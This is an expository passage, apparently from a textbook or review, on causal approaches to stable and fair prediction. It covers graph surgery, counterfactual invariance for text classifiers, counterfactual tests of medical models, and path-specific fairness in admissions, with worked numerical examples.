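Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated data from linear equations that followed the aspirin graph. They compared graph surgery with ordinary regression and with causal transfer learning, a pruning method that uses statistical tests to find features whose relation to the target is the same in all training environments. They repeated the experiment 500 times, each time with 10 training environments and 100 test environments.

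Graph surgery was the only consistently stable method. Causal transfer learning should have chosen the empty set of features, but in 70% of the runs it kept them all and was as unstable as ordinary regression. But ordinary regression had the lowest error near the training environments.

The test favoured graph surgery, which received the true graph while the pruning method had to work from data. The shifts were also extreme. The prescribing coefficient came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in training but ranged from −100 to 100 in the test environments.

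The bicycle-rental test is harder because nobody knows the true graph. The dataset has 17,379 hourly records over two years, and the task is to predict the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, "feels like" temperature, humidity and wind speed. The researchers drew a plausible graph and marked temperature, humidity and wind speed as mutable. For each year, they trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth. They added anchor regression, a method that protects against shifts up to a chosen size. The table gives the mean squared errors.

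| Test season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Causal transfer learning | Graph surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
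| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

Graph surgery had the lowest error in 3 of the 8 cases. Subbaswamy and colleagues write that it tends to beat ordinary regression in seasons 3 and 4, where ordinary regression does badly, and they attribute this to its stability. Year 2, season 3 is an exception, with an error of 54.8 for graph surgery and 47.7 for ordinary regression. That 54.8 is the highest error in the table, even though the method is meant to prevent large failures. Averaged over the eight cases, graph surgery did slightly worse than ordinary regression (34.7 against 33.9). The seasons may not differ enough for stability to reduce the error, or the graph may be wrong.

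There is some reason to doubt the graph, which implies that no subset of the weather features is stable. In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019), two of the same researchers and a new co-author ran a pruning method on the same dataset, and it selected humidity and wind speed as stable. The earlier graph marks three variables as mutable, including these two. Either the graph or the pruning result must be wrong, and the simulations had already shown that such methods often choose badly.

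In the later analysis, the researchers also measured how requiring stability affects average error. They trained one model on all the weather features and another on only humidity and wind speed, each time training on one season and testing on the other three. The model with all features had the lower average error in new seasons, 51 against 58, but its errors spanned a range of 105, compared with 35 for the restricted model. The restricted model is the better choice if avoiding very large errors in any one season matters more than a low average error.

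### A hierarchy of stable predictors

Pruning and graph surgery are two of the three levels in a hierarchy by Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria. The levels differ in how precisely they can remove an unstable arrow from the graph.

| Level | How it removes unstable arrows | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Conditioning | Leaves out features until no path through an unstable arrow is open | Only the observed data |
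| 2. Intervention | Deletes all arrows into a mutable variable | Identification |
| 3. Counterfactual | Deletes or replaces a single arrow | Identification, and usually assumptions about the form of the equations |

The levels are nested, so interventions can achieve everything that conditioning can, and counterfactuals can achieve everything that interventions can.

The extra precision of a counterfactual matters when a variable has both stable and unstable causes. Suppose that a disease and an unrecorded trait both affect a test result, and only the disease's effect varies between hospitals. Intervening on the test result removes the link through the trait along with the effect of the disease. A counterfactual keeps that link because it uses the result the patient would have had without the disease's contribution. If the equations are linear and their coefficients are known, that result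 can be calculated by subtracting the contribution. If the equations are unknown, there may be no way to check the counterfactual result, even by experiment.

The researchers compared the levels on 278,947 emergency-department visits, 2.3% of which involved sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The features were vital signs, age, sex, blood lactate and whether a doctor had ordered the lactate test. Ordering habits vary between hospitals, much like the timing of creatinine tests in the kidney records. The level 1 model left out the lactate measurement and the test order. The level 2 model kept both but treated the order as an intervention. For level 3, the researchers trained a model against the ordering policy that would hurt its performance most. They then simulated 100 hospitals by reweighting the patients in the test set to imitate different ordering policies.

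All three stable models beat an unrestricted one when ordering habits changed a lot. Measured by squared error, the level 3 model had the best worst case, but was only slightly ahead of level 2, which might be preferable on average. Measured by log loss, level 3 was worse than level 2 throughout. This agrees with the researchers' proof that the best worst-case predictor depends on the error measure. A hospital would therefore have to decide which errors matter most to it before choosing a level. The simulated hospitals differed only in the way the graph allowed, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens if the graph is wrong.

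### Getting the graph right

In the aspirin example, a wrong arrow could reverse the advice. People often take aspirin because something hurts, so the recorded pain may have been the reason for the aspirin. In that case the arrow would run from pain to aspirin, the factor P(C | T, A) would depend on prescribing habits, and a predictor built from it would be unstable. Dropping the aspirin column, which fails under the original graph, would work, because pain would no longer be downstream of aspirin. The records alone aren't enough to tell which came first, so somebody has to know when the staff asked about the pain.

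Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, try to reduce the knowledge needed. Their method runs independence tests on pooled data from several environments and draws a partial graph, which leaves the direction of some arrows undecided. The builder then declares which variables are mutable, and the method looks for a predictor that is identified and stable under every full graph compatible with the partial one. They report that a model for predicting patient deaths, built this way, was robust to shifts. Fewer predictors qualify, however, because each must work under many graphs at once.

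The 2026 healthcare framework by Butler and colleagues treats the graph as something that clinicians and engineers revise together. It has four stages:

1. Choose the target, the inputs and the environments where the model will be used.
2. Draw the causal graph and mark where shifts enter.
3. Check whether enough stable information remains, and whether the hospital can afford the solution.
4. Choose a method, such as dropping a feature, reweighting the data or adapting the model after deployment.

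Butler and colleagues don't offer a formal algorithm for choosing a solution, and they accept that an unstable feature may be worth keeping if the expected loss of accuracy elsewhere is small. They also warn that real graphs are often incomplete and that some causes of failure, such as professional norms, may be hard to describe formally. Their case studies illustrate the framework but report no measured results, so they don't show whether teams that follow it build better models.

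In one example about readmission for heart failure, a specialist hospital admits patients who have severe heart failure or severe asthma, which are assumed to be independent in the general population. Among admitted patients, asthma appears to protect against heart failure, because patients without severe asthma were admitted only if they had severe heart failure. The strength of this selection effect depends on the admission policy. Butler and colleagues propose weighting each patient by the inverse of their probability of admission, which requires data on people who were not admitted.

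A case similar to the aspirin example is a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. Its inputs are a blood or spinal-fluid biomarker and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Some clinics prescribe donepezil early and others only when symptoms are advanced. In the graph, unobserved brain damage causes the dementia, the biomarker level and the prescription. Butler and colleagues recommend predicting from the biomarker alone, which works under their graph because the drug influences nothing else in it.

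But if donepezil delays severe symptoms, the graph needs an arrow from the drug to the outcome. Clinics that prescribe it early would then see fewer severe cases at the same biomarker level, so the model that omits the drug would still depend on prescribing habits. Graph surgery would not help either, because the drug and the outcome would have an unrecorded common cause as well as a direct arrow between them, and the search would report failure.

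## A review classifier that must not respond to sentiment

The methods in the aspirin example need a separate variable for everything a model is allowed or forbidden to use. A product review doesn't come divided into such variables, because the same words carry its topic, tone and level of detail, and nobody could list every property that a language model might learn to use. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows how to state a requirement for a model that reads such text without making that list.

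In one example, a classifier predicts from the text of a review whether readers will vote it "helpful", and the prediction should not depend on whether the review is favourable. A developer can check this with a stress test, which changes something that shouldn't matter to see whether the output changes. The classifier fails if changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes its prediction.

Let X be the text, Y the label (helpful or not) and Z the variable that must not matter (sentiment). X(z) is the text that the same reviewer would have written had the sentiment been z. Counterfactual invariance to Z requires the predictor f to give every such version of a review the same output:

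f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), whatever values z and z′ take,

except perhaps in cases that have probability zero. The equation has to hold for each review, not just on average. It also concerns only the output. Readers may really find angry reviews less helpful, and a shop can still forbid its classifier to respond to anger. When Z is a personal attribute such as sex, researchers call the same requirement counterfactual fairness.

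### Dividing the text by cause

Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts according to how each part relates to Y and Z. For the helpfulness classifier, they are roughly:

- The part that sentiment does not influence, such as the topic. The classifier may use this.
- The part that sentiment influences but that has no effect on helpfulness, such as a choice between two equally informative adjectives.
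- The part that sentiment influences and that also affects helpfulness. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers then find more useful.

The analyst doesn't have to specify which words belong to which part. Veitch and colleagues prove that if Z is discrete, a permitted part always exists, and that a predictor is invariant exactly when it depends on that part alone. The analyst still has to determine whether the text influences the label or the label influences the text, and why Y and Z are associated in the data.

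Predicting a review's helpfulness is a causal task, because readers vote after reading the text. Predicting a film's star rating from a review is anti-causal if the reviewer's opinion shaped the text. In the film example, Z is the film's genre, and the stress test changes "Adam Sandler" to "Hugh Grant".

Y and Z can be associated because they share a common cause. For example, people who buy books may write more cheerful reviews and also vote reviews helpful more often. The association can also come from how the data were selected. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict rating in that dataset.

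Veitch and colleagues call the association purely spurious if the rest of the text provides no more information about Y once the permitted part and Z are known. The helpfulness example fails this condition if enthusiasm leads to useful detail.

### What an invariant predictor looks like in ordinary data

A developer cannot check the definition directly, because nobody has two versions of a review written by the same person in different moods. But the causal graph implies that an invariant predictor's outputs satisfy certain statistical independences, which the developer can test for in ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues call these independences the predictor's observable signature.

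| Direction | Further conditions | What invariance implies |
|---|---|---|
| Label influences text | None | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
| Text influences label | Y and Z may have a common cause, but there is no selection on them | f(X) is independent of Z |
| Text influences label | Selection may link Y and Z, but they have no common cause, and the association is purely spurious | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |

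All three results follow from d-separation. In anti-causal data, the permitted part of the text is an effect of Y, so its only connection with Z runs through Y, and holding Y fixed blocks that connection. If the text influences the label and a common cause links Y to Z, then Y is a common effect of the permitted text and that common cause. The path between the permitted text and Z is therefore already blocked, and holding Y fixed would open it.

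Selection makes the data depend on a common effect of Y and Z, which connects the permitted text to Z through Y. Holding Y fixed blocks this connection. But if part of the text both depends on Z and influences Y, holding Y fixed also opens a new path, which is why the last row requires a purely spurious association. The theorem gives no signature for causal data in which both a common cause and selection link Y and Z.

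### Two penalties and the cost of choosing the wrong one

To encourage invariance, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective:

loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is a maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two groups of outputs, a and b, its square is

average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b),

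where k is close to 1 for similar outputs and close to 0 for very different ones. If the two groups have the same distribution, the terms cancel.

The marginal penalty compares the outputs for Z = 0 with those for Z = 1. The conditional penalty makes this comparison separately for examples with Y = 0 and Y = 1, then adds the results. Both penalties need Z, or a proxy such as a star rating for sentiment, only during training. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) presents another penalty for the conditional case. Under certain conditions, this penalty is zero exactly when the conditional independence holds.

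An invented example shows why the choice matters. A classifier must decide whether a review is about clothing, regardless of its sentiment. Topic and sentiment are both balanced, but they take the same value in only 30% of reviews.

| Invented counts | Clothing | Other products |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 150 | 350 |
| Negative review | 350 | 150 |

A perfect classifier satisfies the conditional requirement because, among both positive and negative reviews, it labels every clothing review "clothing" and no others. Yet it incurs the marginal penalty, because it outputs "clothing" for 30% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative ones. As with the ink, making the two shares equal causes mistakes, here at least 200 per 1,000 reviews. A classifier that equalizes the shares with only 200 mistakes has to respond to sentiment.

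The conditional penalty can be just as wrong for causal data. Suppose half of all reviews are detailed, regardless of sentiment, and a common cause makes positive reviews more likely to receive votes. Readers find 80% of detailed positive reviews helpful, 40% of brief positive ones, 60% of detailed negative ones and 20% of brief negative ones. A classifier that predicts "helpful" for every detailed review is invariant to sentiment, and it predicts "helpful" for half of positive reviews and half of negative ones. But among the reviews that readers found helpful, it predicts "helpful" for 67% of the positive ones and 75% of the negative ones. The conditional penalty would therefore push the classifier away from a rule that already meets the requirement.

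### Tests on Amazon reviews

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model then widely used for classification, with each penalty at a range of strengths. Their first test used reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, and the label was whether the review score was favourable. For each review, they flipped a coin to choose one of two suffixes and attached it to very common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". They then resampled the reviews so that the suffix matched the label in 30% of cases.

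Swapping the suffixes gives an exact counterfactual, which is rarely possible with real text. The data are anti-causal, since the reviewer wrote the text to explain the score. The share of predictions that flipped fell as low as 1.4% with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal penalty. A strong enough marginal penalty could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but only with very low accuracy. Flip rates are informative only alongside accuracy, because a classifier that gives every review the same label has a flip rate of zero.

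The next tests used natural wording, with star ratings as a proxy for sentiment. In the anti-causal task, the label was whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. In the causal task, the label was whether a review's helpful votes exceeded a threshold, which the researchers set differently for positive and negative reviews to associate the label with sentiment. For the stress test, they replaced positive adjectives with random negative ones and vice versa.

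In both tasks, the matching penalty made the predictions less sensitive to these swaps. In the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than they were with no penalty. A possible reason, based on the clothing table, is that a classifier can reduce the marginal penalty by responding to sentiment.

### When the association changes

A classifier trained on data where sentiment and label agree 30% of the time can do well by predicting the label opposite to the sentiment. Using only this rule, it would be right 70% of the time on that data, but only 20% of the time in an environment where sentiment and label agree 80% of the time.

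Veitch and colleagues created such environments by varying the level of agreement in the test data. The unpenalized classifiers' accuracy fell steeply as the association reversed, and in the causal task it was worse than chance at 80% agreement. Classifiers with the matching penalty lost less accuracy in the new environments but did somewhat worse in the original one, where they no longer benefited from sentiment. A builder therefore can't choose λ by accuracy on held-out data from the training environment, since this tends to favour a weak penalty.

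They also prove a result about new environments that share the training environment's causal graph and proportion of each label, and differ only in the common cause or the selection that links Y and Z. For anti-causal data, the invariant predictor with the lowest squared error or cross-entropy in the training environment also has the lowest of any invariant predictor in every such environment.

With causal data, the association must be purely spurious, and it may come from selection or a common cause, but not both. If it comes from a common cause, the effects of that cause and the permitted text must also be additive. They aren't additive if, for example, book buyers reward detailed reviews and clothing buyers are put off by them. The value of detail then depends on the mix of customers, so a classifier trained on one mix can't learn how detail will affect buyers in another.

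The theorem compares invariant predictors only with one another, so an invariant predictor may still be worse than one that is not invariant. Imagine that reviewers call a film "funny" only if it is both a comedy and good. Every film called "funny" is then good, at every website and under every mix of genres. But reviewers would not have used the word if the same film had been a horror film, so a predictor that must be invariant to genre cannot use it. Veitch and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that invariance can discard information that is useful everywhere.

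If the association is purely spurious and the data satisfy overlap, this cannot happen, and the best invariant predictor also has the smallest worst-case loss. Under these conditions, any rule that gains from the association in one environment loses when the association reverses.

The review experiments fit the theory well, but the researchers built the environments to differ in exactly the way the theorem allows. Real websites would probably also differ in their products and their share of helpful reviews.

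### Negation is a harder case

The remaining experiment used an association that occurs naturally in the MNLI dataset. Each example is a pair of sentences, and a model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs with a negation word such as "not" in the second sentence are much more often contradictions. Veitch and colleagues took Z to be the presence of a negation word. They treated the task as anti-causal because the annotators had to write a sentence to fit a given label.

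They divided the examples into six groups by label and negation, and measured accuracy in the worst group. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and only slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

However, a model probably shouldn't be invariant to negation at all. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features by whether they are necessary and sufficient for the label. A film director's name is neither. A "not" is often necessary, and even a careful human reader relies on it, because removing it changes the correct label. But it isn't sufficient, because the label also depends on the other words.

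Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of removing a feature from a model's internal representation. They used word overlap between the two input sentences as a necessary feature and a planted "!!" as an irrelevant one. Removing the overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the hardest group of examples, while removing the "!!" made little difference.

This objection applies to invariance but not to the conditional penalty. A reader who understands negation perfectly relies on the word "not" but gives the right label whether or not it is present, and so satisfies the conditional requirement exactly. The better worst-group accuracy shows that the model made fewer mistakes where the shortcut fails. The model may still respond to "not", which would be desirable.

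Eisenstein, a co-author of the 2021 study, reached a related conclusion from a toy grammar in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022). The sentiment of "the pizza isn't delicious" depends on "isn't" as much as on "delicious", so counterfactual invariance gives no reason to single out the negation. Statistical independence doesn't either. If a writer uses "is" and "isn't" equally often with good and bad adjectives, no single word predicts the sentiment, though changing the verb or the adjective reverses it. Eisenstein argues that nobody can define a spurious feature without knowledge of the task.

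### Deciding which structure applies

Since the penalties conflict, the builder has to know whether the label caused the text or the text caused the label, which Eisenstein notes is often debatable. If the writer had a verdict in mind before writing, the text is an effect of the label. If an annotator read the text and then chose the label, the label is an effect of the text. The same reviews could therefore need different penalties depending on where their labels came from.

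Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extended the analysis to several forbidden attributes at once. They prove that no single independence requirement is right for every kind of association. If the permitted features also vary with the environment, as when one hospital sees more women, no amount of observed data can show whether the label causes an attribute or the two are linked by a common cause or by selection. The valid requirements then also have to hold the environment fixed.

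Kaur and colleagues tested this on pictures of digits whose colour and rotation both changed between environments. A method that used the causal structure to choose a requirement for each attribute reached 54% accuracy, compared with 24% for a standard unconditional penalty and 32% for a conditional one. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the new method did slightly better than chance and the standard penalties did worse. The new method also had more information, because the standard penalties compare environments rather than colours, so the choice of requirement may explain only part of the gap.

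Veitch and colleagues also assume in the original theorem that Z and the permitted part of the text have no common cause of their own. This assumption would fail if, for example, clothing buyers were both harsher and more inclined to write about size. Both penalties would then discourage the classifier from using some harmless information about size.

### What independence leaves open

Every invariant predictor satisfies the right signature, but a predictor that responds to Z may satisfy it too. The same was true in the earlier example of randomized ink.

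Suppose half of positive reviews and half of negative reviews mention a colour, and a classifier outputs 1 for positive reviews that mention a colour and for negative reviews that don't. It outputs 1 for half of each group, so the marginal penalty is zero, yet reversing the sentiment reverses every output. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independences limits how often a yes-or-no output would change.

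Such a rule would rarely predict the label well, so training for accuracy probably makes it unlikely. In the suffix experiment, the conditional penalty did make the classifier close to truly invariant, but the independence alone does not guarantee invariance for any individual review.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that Z does not influence, directly or indirectly. If Z influences every input, the predictor has to be constant. A cancer model that had to be invariant to aspirin would therefore be constant, because its only inputs are aspirin and the pain that aspirin relieves. Under graph surgery, which is a weaker requirement, the model can use both inputs.

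This problem is worse when the parts of a text that the forbidden feature influences are hard to separate from the rest. In the suffix experiment, removing the suffix leaves words that the coin flip did not affect. But an unhappy customer may choose different topics, write at a different length and complain about different parts of the shoe. Sentiment may then influence almost all of the review, and a classifier that meets the requirement exactly may be of little use.

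The signature is still useful as a first screen. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for surface cues that a text classifier relies on. It takes examples where a cue is present but the true label contradicts it, and checks whether the classifier predicts the cue's usual label more often than when the cue is absent. To save effort, only cues that pass this screen go on to a test with edited text. The screen could miss a classifier like the colour-and-sentiment one.

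### Testing with edited inputs

Edited inputs test invariance more directly, but an edit usually changes more than the intended variable. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they merely reworded one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The model isn't strictly invariant, but the swaps give little evidence that gender in particular caused the changes.

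Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words. They reanalysed a study that had found medical language models to be sensitive to gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. All five involved adding expressive language and were on the smaller of two models. The method can detect large effects. When asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time after the gender was swapped. The method also detected a small bias in a task about people's professions, where making a biography female shifted the model's predictions from "professor" towards "nurse".

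The adjective swaps in the Amazon experiment change the wording along with the sentiment, so a penalty that made a classifier less sensitive to any edit would look as if it had reduced sensitivity to sentiment. The suffix test has less of this problem because the changed wording is itself the forbidden variable.

For images, researchers now generate the counterfactuals. In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025), Ma, Quinzan and colleagues trained a generator to change a patient's apparent race or sex in a chest X-ray while leaving the rest unchanged, then tested whether a diagnostic model's predictions changed. On synthetic data, the test caught 96.1% of biased models but wrongly flagged 22.0% of fair ones. On two collections of real X-rays, it detected strong bias about 96% of the time and wrongly flagged about 15% of the least biased models.

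The test assumes that the image comes from the sensitive attribute and other factors independent of it. That assumption is questionable when the attribute is sex, because anatomy may depend on it. If the generator changes lung size along with sex, somebody has to decide whether a model that responds to lung size has broken the rule.

Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, generated 16 versions of each X-ray, covering both sexes and eight ages. They made classifiers progressively more biased and checked whether various measures of error rose each time. Ordinary test loss rose in an average of 6.33 of 9 steps, while the counterfactual loss, which is the average loss over the generated versions, rose in 8.66. In one step, they increased a bias that applied only to women. The counterfactual loss rose from 0.724 to 0.771, but the ordinary loss fell slightly,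 from 0.445 to 0.443, and would have hidden the change. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that their measures depend on a realistic generator and a correct causal model.

### Answers in free text

A chatbot's answer is harder to test than a label, because two answers can give the same advice in different words. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) adapt the definition to require roughly the same distribution of conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone when only the race or gender in a prompt changes. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, should not affect it, or could reasonably do either.

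They began with a small language model fine-tuned on conversations that didn't refer to people. It treated the groups alike but wasn't very helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a separate model of human preferences scores highly, made it more helpful but also increased the differences in how it treated the groups.

Demir and colleagues tried several remedies. One penalized any difference between the next-word probabilities under the two prompts. The resulting model did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests. In open-ended answers, however, it inserted remarks about the person's group, and its answers to the two prompts grew less alike as they went on, which a classifier-style test would have missed.

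The most successful remedy compared the quality of the answers rather than their wording. It swapped words such as "he" and "she" so that the answers to both prompts referred to the same person, and scored them all under the same prompt. Training then pushed the average scores together. This model received the best ratings for open-ended answers and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. Like the other remedies, this one slowed the growth of the differences but did not prevent it. Equal average scores do not guarantee equal advice, just as equal shares of "helpful" verdicts do not guarantee an invariant classifier.

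Much depends on how the prompt pairs are labelled, since a doctor's advice should sometimes differ with a patient's sex. Demir and colleagues developed their labelling policy with domain experts and still consider it open to dispute. They plan to publish the prompt pairs but not their rubrics for judging the answers, because they don't want to present their own view of when race or gender matters as the correct one.

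## Allowed and forbidden causal paths in college admissions and recommender systems

Counterfactual invariance forbids a variable from influencing the output by any causal path, while other requirements forbid only some paths. The usual example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020, *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*). The gap disappeared within departments, and some departments admitted women at slightly higher rates. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

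Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, drew a graph of the case with two routes from sex to admission, one direct and one through choice of department. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, consider the route through department choice fair. Someone who thinks schools steer girls away from mathematics might disagree. A university that wants to train a model on its past decisions has to decide whether this route is fair before it can specify what the model may learn from them.

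### Forbidding every path

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, forbid both routes. Their definition requires that, for a person in group a with other recorded features x,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a), for every output y and every other group a′.

Here Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the same person would have received as a member of group a′. The features in x may also change if group membership influences them.

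Deleting the attribute from the inputs can violate this requirement. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, an insurer predicts accidents from whether a driver owns a red car. Aggressive drivers tend to like red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver's liking for red cars equals the driver's aggressiveness, plus 2 for members of that group. If two drivers both have an aggressiveness of 3 and only one belongs to the group, the member's liking for red cars is 5 and the other driver's is 3. An insurer that ignores race charges the member more, but one that knows each driver's race can subtract the 2 and charge both the same.

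As with counterfactual invariance, a model can safely use inputs that an attribute such as race does not influence, but the records may contain none. Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 law students to predict first-year grades. They assumed that race and sex influence both entrance-exam scores and earlier grades, so they had to predict from quantities they inferred. One model used an unrecorded variable called "knowledge". Another used what remained of the exam scores and earlier grades after subtracting the estimated effects of race and sex.

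These models had root mean squared errors of 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model with all the features and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that predicts the same value for everyone, so it doesn't show how much useful information the fair models kept. Kusner and colleagues also acknowledge that, as with the randomized ink, experiments cannot settle which equations behind the counterfactuals are right.

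### Measuring the effect along one path

Counterfactual fairness would forbid a model of Berkeley admissions from reproducing any effect of department choice. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) argues more generally that a decision can be fair without meeting this standard. Chiappa and Gillam's alternative, path-specific counterfactual fairness, requires only that the decision would have been the same if the attribute had been different along the forbidden paths.

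To apply this, one has to separate the effects along the two paths. Consider an invented university with two departments.

| Invented figures | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share who apply to engineering | 80% | 30% |
| Share who apply to English | 20% | 70% |
| Engineering's admission rate | 60% | 50% |
| English's admission rate | 20% | 20% |

Assume for now that nothing else influences both department choice and admission. The calculation takes men as the baseline:

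1. The overall admission rate for men is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52.
2. The overall rate for women is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29.
3. If women chose departments as they would have chosen them as men, but the departments still treated them as women, the rate would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44.
4. The direct effect is 0.44 − 0.52 = −0.08.
5. The effect through department choice is 0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15.

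The two effects add up to the whole gap of 23 percentage points. A university that accepts the route through department choice would still have to remove the 8 points that come from the direct route.

The choice of baseline affects the result. If men chose departments as women do, their admission rate would be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the direct effect measured from this baseline would be only −0.03. The effect is small because only engineering treats the sexes differently, and few women apply to it. A requirement about paths therefore also has to state a baseline.

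Step 3 also needs an assumption that no experiment can check. The step combines the department a person would choose as a man with how the same person would be treated as a woman, and nobody can observe both. Chiappa and Gillam assume that the choice carries no information about the treatment.

### An unrecorded common cause

Now suppose that aptitude, which the university doesn't record, influences both the choice of department and the admission decision. Half the applicants of each sex are strong and half are weak. Men choose departments regardless of aptitude, but only 15% of strong women apply to engineering, compared with 45% of weak women. Engineering admits 80% of strong applicants and 40% of weak ones, whatever their sex. English admits 20% of its applicants, regardless of aptitude or sex.

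These assumptions reproduce the table exactly. Of 1,000 women, 75 strong and 225 weak ones apply to engineering, which admits 60 of the strong and 90 of the weak, or 50% overall. Of 1,000 men, 400 strong and 400 weak ones apply, and engineering admits 320 of the strong and 160 of the weak, or 60% overall. But the direct effect of sex is now zero, because no department treats men and women of equal aptitude differently, and the whole 23-point gap runs through department choice.

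The direct effect could therefore be −8 points or zero, so it is not identified. If the university recorded aptitude, it could do the calculation separately for strong and weak applicants and average the results. Chiappa and Gillam suggest that a model with a hidden variable, fitted to the data, could replace the missing record. Here both explanations fit the data perfectly, so the form the analyst assumed for the hidden variable would determine the answer.

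Whether the university is responsible for differences between men's and women's choices of department is a value judgement, which it cannot settle from the admission records. Even if it decides that only the direct effect of gender on admission is unfair, it still has to find out or assume whether strong female applicants avoid engineering before it can calculate that effect.

### Correcting a prediction

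Once the path effects are known, a builder has to remove the forbidden ones from individual predictions. Suppose a biased entrance test lowers women's scores by 5 points and one woman scores 70. Chiappa and Gillam point out that some earlier methods would discard her score, either by averaging over the scores she might have had or by cancelling the score out of the prediction. They propose instead that the builder compute the score she would have had without the bias, 75, and predict from that. This keeps the information particular to her.

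Removing a path usually reduces accuracy. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) gives a way to divide the total loss among the paths, and reports that fairness and usefulness almost always conflicted on its real datasets. A builder can use this method to see which path's removal would reduce accuracy most, but a path can be unfair even if removing it greatly reduces accuracy.

An allowed path may also need a limit. Suppose that everyone in one group has a predicted 49% chance of success, everyone in another has a 51% chance, and the difference comes entirely from a path that the college accepts. If the college admits everyone above 50%, it admits all of the second group and none of the first, turning a gap of 2 percentage points into a gap of 100. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes requirements that allow this amplification from stricter ones that let a path influence decisions only as much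 as it influences the real outcome.

### A theorem about admissions policies

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) asked what kind of student body such requirements would produce. In their graph, race influences a student's educational opportunities, which influence the student's preparation and test score. Preparation also influences the test score. The college sees only race and the test score. Its admissions decision and the student's preparation influence whether the student graduates.

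In a simulation of 100,000 college applicants, researchers looked for the best admissions policy under each of several causal definitions of fairness. The college valued graduates and gave some extra weight to applicants from a disadvantaged group. Under every definition, another policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy was a lottery that gave everyone the same chance of admission.

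The researchers prove that the first result is typical. For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated, which means that every decision-maker in a certain class would prefer some other policy with the same limit on places. The main assumptions are:

- The decision-makers rank applicants within each group in the same order and agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all. They may differ in how much they value diversity.
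- The value of admitting an applicant varies smoothly, so that large numbers of applicants are not tied. This must also hold jointly for the value of their actual and counterfactual features.
- The groups and the categories of applicants that the fairness definition compares all occur in the population.

"Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a distribution drawn at random from a smooth range of possibilities would have zero probability of being one. The proof starts from the fact that a policy can avoid being dominated only if it admits the applicants above some cut-off in each group. The fairness condition in one category of applicants fixes how the cut-offs relate, and the same cut-offs would satisfy the condition in the other categories only by coincidence. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for a statistical fairness criterion that involves no counterfactuals,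 so the problem is not limited to causal definitions.

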